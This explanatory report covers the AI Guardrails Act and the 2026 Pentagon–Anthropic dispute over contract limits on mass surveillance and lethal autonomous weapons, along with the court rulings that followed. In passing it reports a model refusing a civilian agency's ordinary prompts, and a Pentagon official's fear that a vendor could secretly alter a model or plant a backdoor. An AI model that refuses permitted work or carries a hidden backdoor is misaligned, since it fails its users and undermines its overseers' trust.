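# The AI Guardrails Act and the Pentagon–Anthropic dispute over limits on military AI

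## Contracts, directives and laws: what limited military AI before 2026

The AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113) is a bill to restrict how the US Department of Defense uses artificial intelligence. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced it on March 17, 2026, weeks after the AI company Anthropic lost a dispute with the department over two limits in its contract, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The bill addresses both subjects and adds nuclear launch, but it may set different limits from the contract's, and the question here is how closely the two match.

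Three kinds of rules can restrain the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025: the terms on which a company sells its model, the Pentagon's own directives, and acts of Congress. They differ mainly in who can undo them.

An AI company usually writes a usage policy that states what customers may not do with its model, and a government buyer accepts it or negotiates changes. Once both have signed, neither can change the contract alone. The limits last only as long as the contract, and the government can end almost any federal contract for its own convenience and demand different terms in the next one. If the buyer breaks the terms, the company can bring a contract claim or, where the contract allows, stop supplying the model, but the people the limits were meant to protect generally have no claim.

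This instrument weakened during 2026. In January the Pentagon adopted a policy that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). On June 5 President Trump went further with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders national security agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct at odds with its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is probably the intent, but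 the memorandum never mentions usage policies. Its wording concerns a vendor's power to switch off or alter a system, so it is less clear whether it covers a written restriction that the vendor has no technical means to enforce.

A directive is an internal order that Pentagon officials write and can amend or cancel without asking Congress. The president can also order a change, sometimes abruptly. One sentence of NSPM-11 rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's 2024 policy on AI in national security, along with its "associated guidance". Officers and officials who disregard a directive answer to their superiors, and outsiders can rarely sue over it.

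An act of Congress binds both the president and the Secretary of Defense, and only another act or a court ruling can remove it. When officials break it, Congress can hold hearings or withhold money, inspectors general can investigate, and a judge can order the conduct to stop if somebody can show that it harms them. Such harm is hard to show when programs are secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their communications.

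### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023, according to a March 26 primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2023 text was therefore in force when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out and when Slotkin introduced the bill. NSPM-11 then gave the department 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to issue an update and required a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. A later version may have since replaced the 2023 text.

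The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It is still autonomous if a person watches it and can override it; the directive calls that version "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may also find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and guide the munition to the target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not.

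The directive's general standard requires designers to build weapons in both categories so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate", and nothing in the text requires a person to approve each strike. A commander might exercise that judgment hours before a strike, when deciding to launch a weapon into a given area for a given time. Under supporting rules, the weapon must finish its engagements within a period and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else break off or request further input from the operator. It must also pass realistic tests against an adversary who adapts, and trained operators must have clear procedures for turning its functions on and off.

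Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two stages. Before formal development, the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the system after checking its design, test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before the system is fielded, or released for operational use, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and the three require demonstrated results and a completed legal review. An approved weapon must go through the process again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change so much that they fall outside the original approval. This rule could matter a good deal for software that developers retrain often.

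A drone that patrols a stretch of front for an hour and destroys any tank of a certain model that it finds is an autonomous weapon under the directive, because no operator has chosen the individual tanks and a model is not a specific target group. It therefore needs both reviews, but the directive does not ban it. If the officials approve, the next step in the directive's flow chart is to proceed. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. If an operator had instead marked one formation of tanks and the drone could attack nothing else, it would be semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review.

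Semi-autonomous weapons are the largest exemption from that review. Another covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones by engaging "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. This exempts a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles on its own while a sailor can stop it, but not a sentry gun that selects human targets. Systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt. All exempt systems still go through ordinary testing, legal review and acquisition approval.

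The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the four reviewing officials. The directive sets no time limit or further condition on the waiver. The human judgment standard still applies under a waiver, but the weapon skips the review in which senior officials verify that it meets that standard.

The directive is an awkward fit for a company like Anthropic because it excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon. Under the 2023 definitions, a language model that reads intelligence reports and suggests targets to an officer is either outside the directive, because it fires nothing, or part of a semi-autonomous weapon, because software in such a weapon may cue targets as long as the operator selects them. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International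 Studies, a Washington think tank, argues instead that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted that, much more AI would come under the directive.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly officials have applied the review. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When the group's researchers and others asked at a briefing in January 2023 whether any had done so since, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems. Three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" on the subject. The lack of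 known reviews could mean that the requirement deterred proposals, that exemptions covered them, or that the approvals are secret.

Members of Congress have little control over the text either, since they can question the Pentagon about a directive but don't vote on it. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon to ask how the updated directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake, and whether 90 days left enough time for proper analysis. He asked for answers by June 26.

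### Surveillance, and the data the government can buy

Surveillance has no single Pentagon directive comparable to 3000.09 for weapons. Several layers of rules govern it, and the Constitution is the highest. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and generally requires a warrant before the government searches a home or listens to a call. In the 1970s, however, the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for records they hand to a business, such as bank records or the numbers they dial. The Court narrowed that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which requires police to get a warrant before they obtain a week or more of a person's past locations from a phone company.

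Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government ordinarily needs an order from a special court to wiretap someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The court must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual orders, including their communications with Americans.

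The Pentagon's intelligence units also follow department manual 5240.01, which governs when they may collect, keep and share information about Americans. The current version dates from 2016, and both the defense secretary and the Attorney General must approve the manual. As with Directive 3000.09, the executive branch wrote the manual and can revise it.

None of these layers deals directly with purchases of data. Commercial brokers collect and sell location histories, browsing records and other personal data, much of it from phone apps. In *Carpenter*, the Court ruled on records that the government had forced a company to hand over, not on records that an agency buys. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it was buying phone location data and did not read the decision as requiring a warrant to do so. The Pentagon's manual treats information that the public can buy as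 "publicly available", a category with less strict rules. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to require a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate did not take it up.

AI makes the gap wider in practice. An analyst can follow only a few of the phones in a spreadsheet of a million, while a model can sort through them all, link them to names and summarize each owner's habits. If buying the data is lawful, a contract that permits every lawful use also permits this analysis, unless another rule prohibits it.

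NSPM-11 bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and tells agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy law, but it does not restrict surveillance that the law already allows. The memorandum also states that it creates no right enforceable in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, dismissed the privacy language as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The criticism is fair, at least on purchased data.

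### How a bill reaches law through the defense act

Most bills that a single senator introduces never get their own vote. Those on military subjects can instead become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress passes every year. The act authorizes programs and sets policy for the Pentagon, as Berger, Vera and Johnson explain in *National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2026 Emphasizes Reforms, Speed, and Efficiencies* (2026). It does not provide the money, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes in its account of the previous year's act; separate spending laws do that.

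The House and Senate armed services committees each draft a version of the annual defense authorization act. A senator with a stand-alone bill can ask the committee to include its text in the draft, or offer it as an amendment in committee or on the floor. The stand-alone bill may never advance, but its clauses, often cut down, can become sections of the larger law. Outside groups plan around the act's yearly schedule. On March 27, 2026, ten days after Slotkin introduced the Guardrails Act, With Honor Action (2026), a group that supports veterans in Congress, sent senators a list of 20 provisions to submit for the 2027 act.

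Negotiators from both chambers settle a common text, and they can drop or soften any provision that only one chamber passed. For the 2026 act, the leaders of the two committees negotiated the text themselves without a formal conference, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*. The president signed the act on December 18, 2025.

That law already contains a provision on Directive 3000.09. Section 1061, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, adds section 130g to title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces. Whenever the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements, the Secretary of Defense must notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may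 have a classified annex. Section 1061 also requires the Pentagon to cover legal reviews in the reports on lethal autonomous weapons that Congress had ordered a year earlier.

Congress thus learns of a waiver up to a month after the fact and gains no power to stop it. The notification duty also covers "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot escape it by replacing the directive with a new one. The department could still reduce the number of notices the committees receive by rewriting the directive to exempt more weapons from senior review, because officials would then have fewer requirements to waive.

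## The two limits Anthropic kept in its Pentagon contract

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, set its two limits in a usage policy, and the Pentagon worked under them for more than a year, apparently without objecting. That arrangement ended, and Anthropic later sued. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated August 27, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, begins with a history of the dispute that the two sides largely accept.

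American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, mostly through other contractors such as the data company Palantir. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, models that Anthropic built for national security customers. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), these models are less likely than the commercial ones to refuse work on classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million and gave Google, OpenAI and xAI similar deals.

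By January 2026, Anthropic's contract terms allowed the military to use its AI for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, under a usage policy less restrictive than its commercial one. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those prohibitions were in force, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. The district court concluded that the Pentagon did not regard the restrictions as a security risk at the time.

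### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's complaint, the talks then widened to cover every current and future deployment, which meant reopening terms the Pentagon already worked under. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

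On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the request department policy. In a section of his AI strategy memorandum titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to every department contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported in mid-February that the department was pressing four leading AI companies to accept the same terms, even for weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations.

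The memorandum probably left Michael little room to negotiate. His superior had just told the department to permit all lawful uses, so he could hardly sign a contract that ruled one out. He could still offer language that restated existing law and policy, and most of the concessions he later described were of that kind.

In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote to Amodei hoping Anthropic had changed its view, but Amodei repeated his position on the two limits, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). In a January 15 email, Amodei explained his proposed guardrails in detail. He ended by assuring Michael that they were based on what Anthropic knew about its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations. The court's history quotes this assurance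 but not the proposed clauses.

### What the limits covered

The wording of the limits varied between documents. The broadest version is in Anthropic's public usage policy, quoted during the dispute in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) comes closest to defining either limit.

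| Document | Lethal force | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Public usage policy, as quoted by Breaking Defense | no use to "produce, modify, design, or illegally acquire weapons" | no use to "track a person's physical location, emotional state, or communication without their consent" |
| Pentagon terms, as described by the district court | "lethal autonomous warfare" | "mass surveillance of Americans" |
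| Amodei's statement, February 26 | weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets" | "mass domestic surveillance" |
| Anthropic's complaint, March 9 | "lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight" | "surveillance of Americans en masse" |

The court took its version of the limits from an Anthropic declaration, so it may summarize the contract rather than quote it. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, wrote that Anthropic had defined "lethal autonomous warfare" with "only modest precision", at least in public.

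The loose wording matters most for weapons that a person supervises. Under Directive 3000.09, a drone that selects its own targets is autonomous even if an operator can call it off. Such a drone probably isn't fully autonomous under Amodei's definition, because a person is still in the loop, or under the complaint's phrase "without human oversight." The bare phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" could cover it. CBS News' *Pentagon officials sent Anthropic best and final offer for military use* cites a person familiar with the talks, who said Amodei wanted to keep Claude from making final targeting decisions without any human involvement. None of these versions clearly requires a person to approve each strike.

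The dispute did not cover much of the work that leads up to a strike. Amodei listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's existing military uses, so an officer could presumably ask it to help pick targets. According to an Anthropic spokesman in Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, every version of the company's proposed language would also have allowed Claude to support missile defense and similar uses.

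The limit on mass surveillance sets no numerical threshold for "mass". Amodei said he supported AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, which implies that analysts could still use Claude to investigate a suspected spy. The complaint refers in one place to "U.S. persons", a legal term that normally includes permanent residents, and elsewhere to Americans. Most importantly, the limit covered conduct the law allows. Amodei's example was the government buying records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant.

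### Anthropic's reasons

Amodei's case against lethal autonomy rested mainly on reliability. A language model produces its answers by sampling from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different responses, and some will be wrong but sound certain. An analyst who reads a bad summary may catch the mistake, but nobody has that chance if the output fires a weapon. Anthropic said in its complaint that it had not trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a second lawsuit, warned that an error could contribute to the deaths of American service members or civilians. The person who spoke to CBS News also mentioned unintended escalation and failed missions.

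Amodei added that autonomous weapons could not match the judgment of trained troops and needed oversight that did not yet exist. But he did not rule them out permanently. He called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models reliable enough, but the department had not accepted. The complaint likewise says that Claude cannot do autonomous weapons work responsibly "at least at present". The limit was therefore based on the abilities of current models, though Amodei's statement set no test for later models to pass.

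One technical compromise was to keep Claude in cloud data centers, on the theory that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considered this and found it inadequate, while OpenAI made it a selling point of its contract. The Decoder seems right to object that a model on a server in Virginia can still make the decisions for a weapon abroad, and that the Pentagon is working to move computing power closer to the battlefield.

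Amodei made a different argument about surveillance, telling Michael that AI changes what the government can do to Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He was concerned that a model could piece purchased records together into a profile of anyone. Anthropic also worried about reliability, since Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Legislation would answer the main objection, but a more accurate model would not, because greater accuracy would only make the surveillance more effective. Amodei wrote that such surveillance is legal "only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI, which makes the limit look like a stopgap until Congress acts.

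Anthropic also argued from principle, telling the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values" and erode the purpose for which its founders created it. This argument made compromise harder, and it weakens the claim that the limits merely reflected engineering knowledge. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it for use, and Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of any autonomous weapon, so the Pentagon can reasonably reply that it could judge for itself whether Claude was good enough. Anthropic knows its model better than any customer does, but it knows much less about the weapon, the mission and the safeguards around it.

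### The Pentagon's objections

Pentagon officials considered the limits unnecessary. Spokesman Sean Parnell wrote on February 26 that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. Michael said the same day that law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," he said in an interview for CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*. He wanted to treat AI like any other technology the military buys, and said the department would be responsible if it used AI unlawfully.

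His larger argument, made to reporters in February, was that Congress writes the laws, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations, and a single company should not add "a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but have no say over who runs Anthropic. A writer with no stake in the contract similarly argued in Tech Policy Press that limits depending on a vendor are brittle because they may not survive a change of chief executive or board. The writer also pointed out that if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, voters would have learned less about the administration's approach to military AI.

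Michael also objected on practical grounds, asking what options a base would have against a drone swarm that arrives faster than people can react. He accepted that military AI needed guardrails, but he wanted them "tuned for military applications". In this view, if the limits have exceptions, a commander under attack has to work out whether the vendor's contract covers the case.

The most disputed exchange of the negotiation was about missile defense. According to Semafor, the Pentagon asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help during a missile attack because of its rule on autonomous weapons. People familiar with the administration's account said he answered that officials should check with the company during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false", and people familiar with its side said it had offered an exception for missile defense. Michael later told the court that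 at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits. This may well be the same exchange. If Michael's account is accurate, it is understandable that he found the arrangement unacceptable, but a written exception for missile defense would have made such a call unnecessary.

Michael did not trust written exceptions either. In emails from the court record, he called the guardrails "just not workable" and said the military could not separate defensive weapons from offensive ones. Thinking of future wars, he told CBS News that China might use AI without such limits, so the Pentagon would never promise a company in writing that it would be unable to defend itself.

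The Pentagon's dependence on one supplier made the dispute more pressing. In late February, Claude was the only model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Michael described discovering this reliance as a shock. The discovery followed the American raid in early January that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. After the raid, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude. Michael's filings appear to describe the same inquiry, which they call a challenge to the use of Claude in an operation. The district court found nothing in the government's record showing whether the executive who raised it was worried about Claude's abilities, about legality or morality, or about something else. Before February 27, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

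The weakest of these arguments is that the law already barred both uses. Michael undercut it himself when he complained, in remarks carried by SecurityWeek, that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people". That complaint makes sense only if the Pentagon believed such collection was lawful and wanted to keep the option. The relevant rule on weapons is a directive that prohibits no particular system and that the department can rewrite. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* adds that the key word in the directive's standard is "appropriate", which the government itself has called a "flexible term".

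The argument about democratic authority is much stronger, particularly if every vendor wrote its own rules for the military, but it is less persuasive as a complaint about one vendor. A company that declines to sell its product for two purposes does not set policy for the armed forces as long as they can buy another product. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. But replacing Claude on classified networks would take months, and until then Anthropic's terms did constrain what the Pentagon could do with the best tool it had.

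### What a contractual limit could do

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operations, and Michael wrote that it wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. The district court found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on those decisions beyond its usage policy. It also found that the policy was "a purely contractual limit".

Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the two limits. Once the company delivers a model to the Pentagon or to a contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down that copy, or read the prompts that officials enter. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The company also cannot use an update to change the model without anyone noticing, because it has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before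 anyone uses it in operations.

To enforce the limits, Anthropic would have had to learn of a breach from a partner, a journalist or somebody inside the government. It could find out little for itself, as its question to Palantir after the Maduro raid shows. Once it knew of a breach, it might have protested, brought a claim or declined to supply the next model. A claim would have been complicated because much of the Pentagon's access ran through partner companies, which had agreed to the usage policy and held the contracts with Anthropic.

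A limit of this kind can still change behavior. Government lawyers generally advise officials to follow the contracts they sign, and an officer who planned to use Claude for bulk analysis of Americans' data would have had to ignore a written prohibition. The Pentagon's objection therefore had some substance, even though no technical "veto" existed. The clause bound the department to the extent that the department was willing to honor it or feared the publicity of breaking it.

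Officials also worried that Claude might fail troops in the middle of an operation. Parnell said that unrestricted use would keep Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations", as Fortune (2026) reported on February 27. But a model refuses requests because of its training, which a new contract clause would not change. The government's main example came from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2025 the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to solve the problem. Testing Claude Gov on realistic military tasks would do more to prevent such refusals than adding the words "all lawful uses" to the contract.

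### The last drafts

By mid-February the negotiators were arguing over the wording of individual clauses. On February 15 Amodei wrote to Michael that some of Anthropic's intent might have been lost "in the back and forth on legal language", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). Both men complained about press coverage, though both sides were contributing to it. Amodei had published an essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and unnamed officials were telling reporters that the Pentagon might cut Anthropic off. At one point Michael offered "one more chance to align on core principles" before the two sides parted.

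On February 24 Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth at the Pentagon. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would cut it off from the department and its partners and designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that its products endanger national security systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

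Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. They are not strictly incompatible, since a buyer can depend heavily on a supplier it distrusts. But it is hard to see why the Pentagon would force a company it suspected of sabotage to keep supplying its most sensitive systems.

The Pentagon sent what officials called its best and final offer on the night of February 25. Michael described the concessions the next day. The department would acknowledge in writing the federal laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans and its own existing policies on autonomous weapons, and it had invited Anthropic to join its AI ethics board. But it would not agree in writing to bar the use of Claude for either purpose. Acknowledging current law would not have added any restrictions, so the Pentagon could still have analyzed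 data that it can lawfully buy. The acknowledgment of its autonomous weapons policies might have lost its effect if the department changed those policies.

Anthropic said the offer made "virtually no progress" and came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". A person familiar with the talks told CBS News that the company believed the draft would have let the parties set the restrictions aside at their discretion. Amodei wrote to Michael that the language seemed to "completely remove our redlines", and pointed out that American law permits some domestic surveillance. That evening he published a statement saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the demand. He wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and that Anthropic would help with the transition and keep its models available in the meantime.

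The wording on bulk data may have been the hardest to settle. According to a summary by the news aggregator Coinlive, Amodei told staff in a memo that the Pentagon had proposed removing a clause on the bulk acquisition and analysis of data near the end of the talks. This is a secondhand account of one side's view, but it fits with Michael's complaint about bulk collection of public information. If both are accurate, the parties understood each other well but disagreed about whether the Pentagon should be free to use Claude to analyze data it could legally obtain.

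At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation a little over an hour later.

The talks continued anyway. On the morning of March 4, Michael told Amodei that he had reviewed Anthropic's latest draft with the department's lawyers. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, and he appears to have attached new contract language. Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reports that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei also believed a deal had been very close. That is hard to reconcile with the company's assessment of "virtually no progress" six days earlier, unless one side gave ground after the deadline. Michael may also have been more hopeful than the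 drafts justified. Anthropic received Hegseth's formal letter of designation on the evening of March 4.

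## The supply chain risk designations and the two court rulings

Between February 27 and March 5, 2026, the government took four actions against Anthropic. They differed in scope and legal basis, which is largely why two courts could later reach opposite results.

President Trump's order covered the whole government. Agencies with no military role complied within days, according to the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Treasury and the federal housing finance regulator stopped using Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize it. Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the six-month phase-out.

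Hegseth's post an hour later went beyond the government, declaring that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer emails from civilian customers. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the ban and argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. But he never withdrew it, and at a hearing in March the lawyers refused to agree to a court order blocking it.

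The other two actions were Hegseth's formal designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk on March 3. One invoked 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defense procurement law, and the other invoked 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic received notice of both on March 4, but according to its brief, the written determination under § 4713 did not arrive until March 19. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and told them to write the ban into defense contracts.

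### What the two statutes allow

In 2010, Congress passed the law that became § 3252 out of concern that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. It lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier, as either a contractor or a subcontractor, from national security systems, such as those used to control weapons, command forces or process intelligence. But the secretary cannot use § 3252 to keep a company out of other agencies, or to stop defense contractors from dealing with it on unrelated work.

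The head of any executive agency can use Section 4713 for that agency's own purchases, and it covers information technology more broadly. The agency can exclude a supplier from a purchase or order its contractors to do so. It must normally notify the company first and allow 30 days for a reply. Hegseth used the urgent procedure, which allows an agency to exclude the company immediately and hear its objections later if the agency head finds an urgent national security interest.

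Both laws require an official to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. They define "supply chain risk" similarly, but the differences turned out to matter.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | technology for national security systems | information technology more broadly |
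| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", or "otherwise subvert" a system | the same first two, "extract data", or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Where Anthropic sued | federal district court in California | federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | designation unlawful (August 27) | designation lawful, 2–1 (September 25) |

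### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on March 9. In California, it challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the § 3252 designation. Judge Rita Lin blocked all three on March 26 while the case continued. Lawfare reported that the two sides then agreed to let her decide the case on the written record. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

The Pentagon's entire written case for the designation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war if the company felt the military had crossed one of its limits. He also raised the possibility of hidden biases or backdoors in a system that nobody can see inside. Anthropic submitted sworn evidence that it cannot access a model after delivery, and the government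 offered nothing to rebut it. By the time of the ruling, government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and argued only that the Pentagon no longer trusted the company.

Lin held that distrust of this kind does not make a supplier a risk under § 3252. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. She wrote that a vendor does not become an adversary because it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms", and that if it did, the definition would no longer limit the secretary.

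She also found that Hegseth had skipped a step. In identical letters, he told six congressional committees that no less intrusive measure was available, but neither the letters nor the rest of the record discussed any. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with that. This is the strongest part of the ruling because it depends on the wording of the statute and a very sparse record, not on anyone's motives.

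Motive was central to the First Amendment claim. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that reviews Lin's decisions, requires a company alleging retaliation to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in that response. The government must then prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

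The government argued that the dispute concerned contract terms and involved no speech. Lin disagreed, reasoning that an argument about how the state should use powerful AI is a matter of public concern even when it arises from a negotiation. She relied heavily on officials' own writing as evidence of motive. Hegseth had condemned the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a post. Michael had written in a memorandum that Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" was one reason the risk had grown. Nobody in the government had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, although the two limits had been in place for about two years.

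Later events also cast doubt on the fear of sabotage. Michael was still trying to close a deal on March 4, the day after the designation. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use it.

It is harder to show that the government would have left Anthropic alone if the company had refused quietly. Amodei's statement of February 26 both rejected the contract term and criticized the demand for it, so the timing does not show which of the two the government was responding to. Lin pointed to a court filing in which the government said it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that signing would not have spared Anthropic the designation. That inference seems weak, because Hegseth had presented the designation on February 24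 as the consequence of not signing. Her evidence is much stronger on the contractor ban, which served no security purpose that the government was willing to defend.

The government gets more leeway over speech when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin decided that the government had not acted as a customer here, because it shut Anthropic out of every agency and penalized private companies for dealing with the company. She added that Anthropic would win even under the more lenient test. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say yes or no when asked whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, though Lin thought precedent had already settled that it would be.

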